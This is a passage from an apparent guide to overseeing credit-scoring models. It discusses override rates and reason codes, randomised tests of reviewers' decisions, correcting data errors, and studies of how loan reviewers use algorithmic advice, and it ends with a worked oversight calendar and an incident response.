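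Reviewers can record the reason for an override by picking a code from a list or writing free text. Codes are easy to count, so a validator can check whether loans overridden for "income recently restored" default less often than other overridden loans. But a reviewer in a hurry will pick the first code that roughly fits, and no list covers everything. Free text captures unusual cases, but someone has to read it all. Lenders probably need a code plus a sentence about the particular facts, with a link to any supporting document. If "other" becomes one of the most common codes, lenders can use the sentences to identify which codes are missing.

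### Override rates and the lost cut-off

Suppose that in one month reviewers approve 120 of the 4,000 applicants below the cut-off and decline 60 of the 6,000 above it. By the FDIC's formulas, the low-side override rate is 3%, the high-side rate is 1%, and the overall rate is 1.8% of all applicants. But if reviewers saw only 900 of the files, they disagreed with the model in 20% of the cases they reviewed. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator. The same is true of a rule of thumb that BankersOnline, a trade website, once gave a reader: OCC examiners would look for discrimination if a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. The site described the rule as word on the street and said it wasn't in the written examination procedures.

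The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". The invented lender's committee chose a cut-off of 620 knowing that about 3% of approved borrowers would default. Overrides could raise that rate without anyone deciding to accept more risk. If reviewers approved 1,000 people who scored below 620 and had an average default risk of 10%, the lender would have 100 more defaults. The overall default rate would rise to 4%, and expected monthly profit would fall from €555,000 to €280,000.

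Heavy overriding also makes the model harder to evaluate, because default rates below the cut-off then partly reflect whom the reviewers picked.

Overriding a model's decisions can also lead to unequal treatment. In guidance it has since withdrawn, the OCC (1997) listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had found. Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, explained in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that frequent overriding may mean lenders don't apply their criteria uniformly. He did not object to overrides that help a bank expand in some area if the bank makes them "on a fair and equal basis".

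Unequal overriding can be hard to see in the usual reports. Model 1 declines 2,380 people in group A and 1,620 in group B. If 90 of the 120 low-side overrides go to group A and 30 to group B, a declined applicant in group A is about twice as likely to get one (3.8% against 1.9%). The adverse impact ratio is still 0.70, so the monthly check would not detect the difference. To find it, the lender has to compare override rates among people with similar scores.

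A high override rate can also mean that the reviewers are right and the model is missing something important. According to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, banks generally set limits for both kinds of override and may adjust the model or the cut-off based on how overrides perform. The FDIC accepts a temporary rise while staff get used to a new scoring system. It is also suspicious of lenders with no exceptions, because their policy may be too vague to break. It therefore makes more sense to treat a breached limit as a reason to investigate than as a ban on further overrides. The current US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't mention overrides.

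### Did the reviewers do better than the model?

Of the 120 people approved below the cut-off, 9 (7.5%) default within twelve months. The model predicted 12 defaults (10%), so the reviewers seem to have picked well.

With so few loans, however, the 95% interval for the true default rate runs from about 4% to 14%. If the reviewers had no skill and the model's 10% estimate was exactly right, nine or fewer defaults would still happen about 23% of the time. The lender therefore can't tell from this result whether the reviewers added anything. At the same observed default rate, it would need about 550 overrides, or nearly five months' worth, before the interval excluded 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, it would need about 1,050.

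The model's forecast may also be the wrong comparison. If defaults that year were a quarter below forecast at every score, we would expect 7.5% of these borrowers to default even without any help from reviewers. A better comparison is with borrowers with similar scores whom the lender approved at random, as in the trials described earlier.

The 120 loans defaulted less often than forecast but still lost money. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 4.8%, so with nine defaults it loses €17,250. The OCC suggests comparing low-side overrides with the lowest score band above the cut-off. It thinks the highest-scoring overrides should in theory do better than these marginal passes, presumably because someone looked at each file and found a reason to lend. The invented lender forecasts a 4.2% default rate for that band. The overrides defaulted much more often, though the interval for their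 default rate only just includes 4.2%, so one month of data can't settle this question either.

Smaller groups are even less informative. In the OCC's sample tracking report, 100% of approved loans with scores below 600 went bad, but there were only two such loans. Banks also typically track overrides by analyst. If six equally skilled reviewers make 20 of the 120 overrides each, and the true default rate is 10%, at least one of them will more likely than not have no defaults. That reviewer's record would probably be due to luck, so it would be a poor basis for a manager to reward them.

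The reason codes also have to stay on the loans. The FDIC notes that managers often keep exception codes after the condition that prompted them has ended, and tells examiners to check whether removing codes distorts the tracking. Suppose 40 of the 120 borrowers had been in their jobs too briefly, and staff delete the code once each has worked long enough. Borrowers who keep their jobs are more likely to repay. If all nine defaulters are among the remaining 80, the default rate for overrides appears to be 11% instead of 7.5%.

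### Testing refusals above the cut-off

When a reviewer declines someone above the cut-off, the lender makes no loan and has no outcome to record. The applicant might have defaulted, or might have borrowed from a competitor and repaid in full. Default figures include a reviewer's bad approvals but not their bad refusals, so a lender that judges reviewers by defaults alone encourages them to refuse too many people.

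The most direct solution is to approve some of these applicants anyway, at random. The reviewer first records the decision to decline, and the system then approves half of the 60 high-side overrides each month. After six months the lender has 180 loans. If 3% default, as the model predicted, that is about 5 loans, and the lender earns about €17,000. If the reviewers were right and the true risk was 10%, about 18 default and the lender loses about €50,000. The two results are different enough to tell apart. The lender would have to exclude suspected fraud cases and anyone it can't lawfully lend to.

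BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* reports that some high-volume lenders briefly approved every applicant, giving low credit limits to those they would normally have declined. They did this to learn about people whom the scoring system rejects, but the same loans can also test high-side overrides if reviewers record what they would have decided.

A lender that assigns files to reviewers at random can estimate how often applicants approved only by lenient reviewers default, without making extra loans. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 950 of 1,000 files and 38 borrowers default, while a strict one approves 850 of another 1,000 and 30 default. If the strict reviewer would approve roughly the same people as the lenient one, minus 100, about 8% of those 100 would default. With only 1,000 files each, chance could easily produce a difference of eight defaults, so the lender needs several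 thousand files per reviewer. The lender also learns nothing about applicants whom every reviewer would refuse.

### From one complaint to everyone with the same error

Some overrides are unfinished corrections, in which the reviewer finds an error in the data but changes only the decision. In application 48213, reviewer R7 approved the loan after a bank's letter showed that a recorded missed payment was false, but the score stayed at 605. With the record corrected, the applicant would have passed at 625 without an override. The override helped this applicant but left the error in the data that developers will later use for training. It also makes R7 look like a good judge of risk, although R7 only spotted an error.

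A successful complaint or appeal should add a linked entry to the audit trail and leave the original record unchanged. The new entry records the disputed value, the evidence, the corrected value, the score the same model version returns with it, the new decision and the cause of the error. The lender keeps the old value to replay the original decision and uses the corrected one to train the next model.

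The lender then has to look for other applicants with the same problem. Suppose the letter in application 48213 says that a computer failure in July 2025 made the bank reject valid direct debits. The lender searches for every later application in which that bank reported a missed payment for July, and finds 140. Removing the missed payment adds 20 points to each score. Of the 140 applicants, 55 had already passed and 60 still fail. The other 25, who scored between 600 and 619, should have passed. The lender can offer them a new decision and tell the bank and the credit bureau about the error. Most of them probably never complained, since they may not have known the bureau's file was wrong.

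The OCC describes reports that similarly sort scoring errors into significant ones and minor ones that wouldn't have changed the decision. "Minor" is a poor description if the lender sets interest rates by score, because some of the 55 who passed have been paying too much.

The FDIC's *Portfolio Management* recommends a comparable search after loans go bad. In what it calls a post-mortem, management identifies and corrects the weak points that contributed to the failure and deals with any remaining risk from similar actions. A bank has an obvious reason to do this for loans that lost money, but a wrongly declined applicant causes no visible loss, so the search may never happen unless someone is assigned to do it.

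The FDIC also treats a high or rising number of complaints as a possible sign of underwriting problems. The lender should count complaints by cause, including those it rejected, because ten unproven complaints about the same bank may also justify a search.

### Changing the cut-off or the model

The right response to a deviation depends on its cause. If the change in borrowers' behaviour is small and likely to pass, the FDIC thinks the lender may not need to act. If it is large and likely to last, adjusting the cut-off is one of the most common responses and often the easiest. The OCC suggests recalibrating or rebuilding the model for permanent, systematic deviations and making only minor strategy changes for temporary ones.

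Suppose a lender raises its cut-off to exclude applicants like the 500 riskiest borrowers in its middle band, who account for 35 of the band's 104 defaults. Its monthly profit should rise by about €59,000. But the lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejects would have defaulted, and if defaults fall, the economy may be the reason. To check, it can still approve 50 of the 500 at random each month, at a monthly cost of about €5,900. After a year, it would know the group's default rate to within about two percentage points. The FDIC describes a similar method for managing existing card accounts, in which a bank tries a "challenger" strategy on some accounts and keeps its current strategy for the rest.

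A cut-off still needs a record even if it doesn't count as a model under supervisory rules. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* call for clearly documented controls over rule-based methods that aren't models.

Suppose the invented lender applies an overlay that deducts 10 points from everyone in a district where a factory is closing. On its scale, 10 points correspond to a 41% difference in the odds of default. An applicant with 627 points falls to 617 and fails. The decision record should contain both scores, or a replay won't match it. The lender should also test the overlay for differences between groups, since the original model's tests didn't cover it and many people in the district may belong to group B.

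Overlays also tend to outlast the reason for them, so they need an expiry date. The Prudential Regulation Authority's draft *Model risk management principles for banks* (2022) proposed that exceptions in the use of a model be temporary, subject to adjustments such as overlays, and reported to senior management. In its final policy, *PS6/23*, the regulator acknowledged that these adjustments are an important way to manage risk. It also expects independent reviews of whether they are adequate, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Federal Reserve lists overlays among possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected and leaves the choice to each bank's policy.

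If the odds of default are 25% higher than forecast at every score, the developer can recalibrate the model by correcting the table that turns scores into probabilities. This changes no decisions as long as the cut-off stays at 620. But the break-even default rate of 4.8% now corresponds to a score of about 626, so the committee has to decide separately whether to move the cut-off. If it does, the audit trail should record the two changes as separate interventions. Otherwise a validator might credit the new table with a fall in defaults that came from declining more people.

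Returning to an earlier version corrects only later scores. Suppose the lender installs version 19 of its feature code on a Monday and discovers on Thursday that it wrongly counts overdrafts as card debt. After going back to version 18, the lender still has to replay the roughly 1,000 applications from those three days on both versions and contact people whose decision changes. It also has to check that version 18 still works with current data, because the bureau may have changed its file format since.

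**Suspension.** If each application took the 14 minutes that R7 spent on application 48213, reviewers would need about 2,300 hours to decide a month's 10,000 applications. That would occupy about 16 full-time employees, and few lenders have that many to spare. A partial suspension may be more realistic. For example, the lender could keep approving the top band automatically and send all other applications to reviewers in order of arrival. It should keep collecting the model's inputs so that it can later score these applications with the repaired model and compare the results with the reviewers' decisions.

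### The chronology log

Card lenders recorded such changes in a chronology log, a simple dated list that served as an audit trail, long before anyone designed one for AI. Besides the cut-off changes and campaigns mentioned earlier, the FDIC includes new regulations in the log, and the OCC adds changes to collection strategies and override rules. The invented lender also records what it expects from each change.

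| Date | Event | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | Advertising moves from radio to a price-comparison website | Same number of applicants, same mix of scores |
| 9 February 2026 | Reviewers may accept bank statements in place of payslips | 30 more low-side overrides a month |
| 16 February 2026 | Staff call late payers after 10 days instead of 20 | Fewer borrowers more than 30 days late |

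By August, 72 of February's borrowers are more than 30 days late, when the lender expected 54. Staff can use the log to identify possible causes and the decision records to test them. The earlier phone calls should have reduced arrears, so they are an unlikely cause. The lender expected 6 late payers among borrowers who came through the website but got 20, and expected 48 among everyone else but got 52. The website therefore seems to attract borrowers whose scores understate their risk. Without the log, the lender might have recalibrated the whole model and overcharged everyone else.

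Gradual changes are easier to miss. The FDIC gives the example of a bank that raises credit limits, or sends more of its offers to people with lower scores, without changing the minimum score. Each step seems too small to log, but together they can change the portfolio's risk considerably. A lender can catch such changes by adding a quarterly entry that compares average limits and scores with those of a year earlier. Software can log new model versions and cut-offs automatically, but a person has to notice when a competitor leaves the market.

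The log also can't separate the effects of two changes that begin together and affect the same people. If the lender had relaxed its rules on payslips only for applicants from the website, it couldn't have told which change caused the arrears. It could have avoided this by introducing the changes a few months apart, or by applying the new payslip rule to a random half of those applicants.

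## What reviewers do with the information they are given

A reviewer can rely on a credit score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount the advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only automation bias, but in studies of lending, people have often departed from the model, with both good and bad results.

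### People against an algorithm, and with one

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, who decide whether and on what terms to lend. The experiment covered two million applications in 40 US states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. For the invented lender, the same relative reduction would cut defaults from 180 a month to about 168.

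People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. Their results got much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. This is a concern for lenders that automate the easy cases and refer the difficult ones to people. But the experiment compared people and the algorithm working separately, so it doesn't show how well people do when they can see a model's recommendation and override it.

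In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) report an experiment with suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network gave each customer a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommendation, with instructions to move it if they had private information about the customer. The slider started at the model's figure and ran from "Conservative" to "Aggressive". Neither group knew about the experiment.

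Suppliers had already been departing from the recommendations, and those with the slider increased their departures by 18% more than the others. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group.

Nearly all of this gain came from private companies without social media accounts, for which little public data is available to a model. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts. It made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Orders grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider, so some of them may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they had no order data for individual customers.

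Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The results may also not apply to ordinary loans, because trade credit carries no explicit interest rate. The researchers didn't register their analysis plan in advance, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. Moving the slider also changed the credit report that many suppliers needed to document an approval. An auditor who read that report might not have known that a person had set the credit line.

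### What loan officers add and what they cost

At a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back to work alongside the AI, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates meant that it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

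The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend an approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

These officers departed from the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. On average, officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer terms. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 on the AI's, a difference of 9%.

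That is weak evidence that officers chose borrowers better than the AI. Profit rose much less than the amount of credit, so the officers may simply have lent more money to people who would have repaid anyway. The profit estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. Actual losses of principal were too rare to study, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively, sometimes by contacting borrowers' relatives. For 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit.

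Comparing loans within the sample is more informative. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments, among other data, to find out when officers did better or worse relative to the AI. The table gives the difference in percentage points of the amount lent, so −1.00 means 1,600 yuan less profit on a loan of 160,000 yuan.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
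|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support for the borrower | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for data the AI has already used | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
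| Officer decides during the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The benefits in the first two rows are less certain than most of the costs. In a further test, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount whatever their limit, up to the limit the AI recommended. The benefit of mentioning family support fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The costs of shared origins, lagging behind colleagues and loans from other lenders remained significant.

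On 1 July 2024, the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of the loans they had approved. Afterwards, shared origins did much less harm, but officers lost more value in the busiest hours and on borrowers with other loans. Chen and colleagues attribute the greater losses on borrowers with other loans to algorithm aversion, because the AI is better at analysing complicated debts. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". The new evaluation may not explain all of these changes, because it applied to every officer and the company separated its loan officers' department from its sales department at around the same time.

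The study also excludes refusals. The company told the researchers that privacy law prevents it from keeping information on rejected applicants, and that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves.

### Seeing the model's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Tian Lu and colleagues report a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm's help. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. The article's introduction describes this as encouraging people to evaluate the AI critically, which makes it sound more like an instruction to disagree than it was.

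Evaluators who saw the factors the algorithm highlighted didn't overrule it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so. They were more likely to disagree when its output seemed inconsistent, as in a hypothetical case where it recommended refusal although most of the highlighted factors were favourable. These disagreements tended to correct real mistakes, and the evaluators wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more who would default. However, disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

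Explanations may help reviewers only when they also have more information about applicants. *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, which varied how much information evaluators received about applicants and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only the extra information or only the explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone, and gaps between men and women narrowed. The evaluators apparently started with the factors shown in the explanations and connected them with other facts in the file that the machine had overlooked.

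### Advice that discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources.

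First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. In the banking version, each received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They could return any amount to the lender, and returned 108 on average. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would return a lot. The "generic" model used gender and nationality. Leaving these out of the "fair" model lowered accuracy from 92% to 85%.

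Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models, and earned money based on how much an applicant they had chosen returned. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and how each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two models equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice.

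This weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. The generic model, which favoured men and Germans, led people to discriminate against women and Italians. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that a lender's reviewers are filtering out the model's bias.

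Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Returning play money is different from repaying a loan over three years, and real reviewers seldom have to choose between two applicants. The finding that people didn't treat the biased model more cautiously, despite the warning, probably generalizes better than the exact figures.

Human review can also add bias that the model lacks. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines the common practice of sending a model's least certain cases to a person. Suppose the invented lender's model narrowly approves 100 people in each group and refers all 200 to reviewers, who then decline 5 from group A and 15 from group B, widening the gap between the groups. The paper also cites research in which most overrides by lenders were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage,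 so lenders shouldn't expect reviewers' low-side overrides to offset the wider gap.

Some of the German bank employees HIIG interviewed couldn't say what kind of system they were using, so they had no good basis for deciding when to question it. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much, and that a badly designed screen may lead people to overlook information or enter it wrongly. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's decisions were right.

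### When discretion helps

People improved on the model in some of these studies and did worse than it in others. One explanation is that discretion helps when reviewers know something the model doesn't and have no stake in approving the loan, but does harm when incentives or bias drive the decision. None of these experiments varied both information and incentives, so this interpretation has to be checked against each of them.

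In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the models used only characteristics that the professionals could also see, so the professionals had no extra information. They earned money only for choosing applicants who returned more, so they had nothing to gain by approving bad ones. Their own preferences still influenced their choices, and departing from the advice cost most of them money.

The Chinese results mostly fit too. Officers seemed to do better when they had learned something in the interview, and did worse when they needed more approvals. Shared origins could have helped or hurt, since an officer may know more about a borrower from the same place but may also want to do them a favour. The net effect was clearly negative, so favouritism seems to have outweighed any extra knowledge.

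The slider experiment supports the claim about information but not the claim that reviewers must have no stake. Suppliers always want to sell to their customers, yet their discretion improved payment on average. Costello and colleagues found that discretion did harm only where competition made suppliers especially keen to sell. They also found that suppliers departed further from the model for newer customers, which is surprising if suppliers learn about their customers over the years. Suppliers explained that they investigate new customers thoroughly, when the model has little history to learn from.

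According to Chen and colleagues, underwriters in the car loan experiment had an incentive to price loans too low to win business. Jansen and colleagues found a larger gap between people and the algorithm where such conflicts of interest were likely. They also found that people did worse on complex loans, which they attribute partly to people's limited capacity to analyse them. An honest, well-informed reviewer can still misjudge a complicated file, especially at a busy time of day.

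*The Power of Disagreement* is the hardest to reconcile with the other studies. Its evaluators apparently didn't need private information to improve on the algorithm, because they could spot mistakes from the algorithm's explanations. Other differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to disagreement without improving the results.

Together, the studies support a somewhat different rule, that reviewers are most likely to help when they have specific evidence that a particular score is wrong, enough time to weigh it, and no strong reason to want a certain answer. The evidence can be a fact from outside the file or a contradiction within it. Parental leave in HIIG's interviews is an example of the first kind, although nobody reported whether those parents repaid. By this rule, the informational overrides described earlier deserve more trust than those based on intuition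 alone.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

The table shows how the invented lender might redesign the screen for application 48213. In the original record, reviewer R7 saw the score and the model's reasons before reading the bank's letter about the payment wrongly recorded as missed.

| Step | What R7 sees or enters | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First opinion | The application, the bureau file and the bank's letter, without the score. R7 enters "approve", "decline" or "unsure" | Inferred |
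| 2. Score | 605, with a default probability of 7.8% and a range around it | People playing loan officers relied more on advice shown with high confidence; the benefit is inferred |
| 3. Reasons | "Recent missed payment", next to the letter that disputes it | Field experiments tested explanations together with more information; this layout is inferred |
| 4. Decision | Approve, decline or correct the data, with a reason even if R7 agrees with the model | The Chinese lender requires reasons, but nobody tested the effect |
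| 5. Feedback | A year later, how loans approved for the same reason performed | Professionals asked for feedback, but nobody tested it |

Reviewers can record an opinion before they see the score. Someone who sees 605 first may read the rest of the file looking for confirmation. Recording an opinion first also lets the lender measure how often the score changes people's minds. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), participants playing loan officers rated each application, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their rating. All of them worked in this order, so the experiment didn't test whether it is better than showing the score first. The main drawback is time, since R7 has to read the whole file even when the score alone would have settled the matter.

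A reviewer can't tell from a default probability of 7.8% alone how reliable the estimate is. If it is based on 5,000 similar borrowers, the true rate is probably between 7% and 9%. If it is based on 40, of whom 3 defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%, and the reviewer should give more weight to their own information.

However, displaying a model's confidence could make reviewers less likely to catch its high-confidence errors. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people relied more on an AI's loan recommendations when it showed high confidence. Most had little experience of lending, so professionals may react differently. Before displaying ranges, the lender should check that estimates with narrower ranges are more accurate.

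Reviewers may infer how certain a model is from the design of a control. Costello and colleagues worried that suppliers would take a wide slider as a sign that the recommendation was uncertain. They got similar results after accounting for the slider's width, but a lender designing such a control should still explain how it sets the limits.

The two field experiments support showing the model's reasons next to the facts behind them, so that a reviewer can notice when they don't match. If the screen showed only "recent missed payment", R7 would have no reason to doubt it. But explanations don't guarantee that anyone will use a model well. Gaudeul and colleagues showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and people still mostly ignored good advice. Both of their models came with explanations, so the experiment didn't test what the explanations added.

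If reviewers have to give a reason only when they override the model, agreeing is the quickest way to finish a file. The invented lender's reviewers agree with the model on 720 of the 900 files they see each month, and under this rule the lender would have no evidence that anyone had thought about those 720. Writing a one-sentence reason for each would take about 12 hours a month, at one minute per file. The sentence should name a fact from the file, since "agree with score" would show only that the reviewer had filled in the box.

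Longer comments were associated with better results at the Chinese lender, but requiring a minimum length wouldn't necessarily help. Officers probably wrote more when they had learned something useful, and forcing everyone to write more would mostly add padding.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. One reviewer makes too few overrides for the results to mean much, so the lender should pool results across reviewers, group them by the reason for the override, and show them to the whole team.

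Feedback should also cover refusals of applicants who would have repaid, which default figures leave out. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, participants lost money both for refusing someone who would have repaid and for approving someone who wouldn't. This was possible because the study used past loans with known outcomes. A lender could build training exercises from its own old loans and give reviewers immediate feedback on both kinds of mistake.

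Other displays in the office matter too. The Chinese company showed officers' approvals in real time on a large screen in its meeting room to create peer pressure. Officers who were behind made worse decisions, and the effect grew after the company began to reward quality. The researchers had no comparable office without such a screen, but it seems sensible not to show reviewers a running count of approvals.

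Lenders can run some of the missing tests themselves. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) argues that researchers should study the whole setting in which people use an algorithm, as well as the algorithm. The invented lender could show reviewers the score first on a random half of its referred files and last on the other half. After six months, with 2,700 files in each half, it could detect a difference of about three percentage points in how often reviewers overrule the model. It would take at least another year to learn whether the changed decisions were better. To judge the extra refusals, the lender would again have to approve some of those applicants at random.

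## Making oversight part of routine work

Most of the checks described so far are quick, but each depends on somebody remembering to do it. In a busy month, the validator may put off the override review, and nobody will notice. The invented lender therefore gives every check an owner and a due date, and treats a missed deadline like any other deviation.

### The oversight calendar

| When | Who | Task | Who acts on the result |
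|---|---|---|---|
| Every morning | Software, then the data engineer on duty | Compare the previous day's files with the expected counts | Data engineer, or the head of retail credit if decisions may be wrong |
| Fifth working day of the month | Validator | Deviation report on scores, approvals by group, arrears and year-old loans; replay of 200 decisions | Risk committee |
| Every quarter | Validator and compliance officer | Override review: reasons, rates by group at similar scores, results of older overrides | Risk committee and the reviewers' manager |
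| January to March | Risk committee | Set the tolerance, compare models again, sign a new trade-off report | Head of retail credit |

How often a check runs depends on how fast a fault can do harm and how fast evidence accumulates. An empty data field can distort a whole day's decisions, so the lender checks for empty fields every morning. A quarter's 360 low-side overrides are enough to show which reasons reviewers give most often but too few to show whether the reviewers choose well, so the validator pools a full year of overrides when analyzing defaults.

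The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, published a consultation report on AI in June 2026. It describes thresholds, preferably set before the results come in, for deciding which results are acceptable, which need investigation, and which signal serious trouble. Each line of the monthly report gives the expected value, the observed value, the limit, and a case number if the result crossed the limit.

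The committee reopens the trade-off report every year even if none of its triggers has fired, because the triggers cover only what someone foresaw. For example, if the lender's own borrowing costs rise, a tolerance of 5% of profit may no longer make sense, but no trigger would fire. By March 2027 the committee will also have nearly a year of repayment data from the 200 trial loans.

### One alert from start to finish

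In an earlier example, the credit bureau changed its file format and the lender's code read the empty field for missed payments as zero. Suppose this happens at the start of Tuesday 13 October 2026. About 40 of the day's 330 files would normally contain a missed payment, and the count would rarely fall outside 22 to 57 by chance.

| Time | Who | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October, 07:00 | Monitoring software | Finds no missed payments in Tuesday's files and opens a case | None |
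| 07:50 | Data engineer | Checks the stored bureau responses and finds that the bureau renamed the field | 09:00, when the case would pass to the head of retail credit |
| 08:30 | Head of retail credit | Holds all approvals with scores below 655 | 10:00 |
| 15:00 | Developer and validator | Developer repairs the code; validator replays 50 files, and the system rescores the held applications | End of the day |
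| 16 October | Developer | Replays the 350 applications scored before the hold; ten passed only because of the fault | Two working days |
| 19 October | Head of retail credit | Sends six unsigned offers to reviewers and honours four signed loans | Three working days |
| 22 October | Validator | Counts 271 files with missed payments in a week, against 277 expected, and closes the case | Eight days |
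| 14 January 2027 | Validator | Submits a test file without the field, which the repaired code should refuse | Three months |

The limit of 655 comes from the scorecard. Missed payments are worth between 0 and 35 points, and the faulty code gave everyone 35, so anyone who scored at least 655 would have passed even with 0. Most approved applicants score lower, and reading their files by hand would take about 40 hours a day, so they wait until the code is repaired. Going back to the previous version wouldn't help, because it can't read the new format either.

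The fault only raised scores, so no applicant had a reason to complain. The lender could have found it sooner with a second check for long runs of files without a missed payment. A run of 80 should happen by chance only about once in two years, and the lender would have reached 80 in about six hours.

### Building the steps into the software

The FSB's report describes aims and leaves the software to each institution. What follows is one possible design.

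The lender's deployment software installs a model only if a signed trade-off report contains the fingerprint of that exact model file. If a developer retrains the model after the committee signs, the fingerprint changes and the release fails. Urgent repairs, like the one on 14 October, go live under a waiver that ends after 30 days.

This block checks only that a report exists, and a committee in a hurry can sign a poor one, so the lender should count how many releases the committee has turned down. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the model didn't consistently beat the existing one and that its training data didn't resemble the data it would be used on, so the bank postponed it and kept the old model. If a committee has never turned down or postponed a release, the developers may be excellent, or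 the committee may not be reading the reports.

Each alert opens a case with a named owner and a deadline, and an ignored case goes to the owner's manager. Whoever makes the repair can't close the case. Reviewers can't save their work until they pick a reason code and write a sentence, and the software doesn't suggest a code. Reviewers can still type something meaningless, so the quarterly review includes a check for sentences repeated word for word.

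Each adjustment has an end date. The overlay that deducts 10 points in the district with the closing factory expires after six months unless the committee renews it. A calendar reminder would be weaker because the overlay would stay in place if nobody acted. Default odds in the district may still be high when the overlay expires, so the software warns the committee a month ahead.

The lender keeps the previous scorecard installed so that it can switch back if needed. The old scorecard scores every application in the background, but the lender doesn't use the results. This takes almost no computing power for a model that adds up points, and it shows every day that the old scorecard still works with current data. Twice a year, staff practise switching back on a copy of the system.

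### Testing the oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: that people take over when the system fails, that they catch its errors, and that they and the system together do better than either alone. A lender can test the first two fairly cheaply, but the third needs randomised comparisons like those in the previous section.

A lender can run a drill to test whether its staff could take over from the model. Suppose it simulates a day without automatic decisions, and six reviewers who set aside all other work get through a little over half of the files. The lender would learn that its realistic fallback is the previous scorecard, with people reading only some of the files.

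Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes. The validator adds files with known faults, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip, to the queue, along with correct files for comparison. The validator withdraws all of these files before any decision takes effect. Reviewers know that tests happen but not which files are tests.

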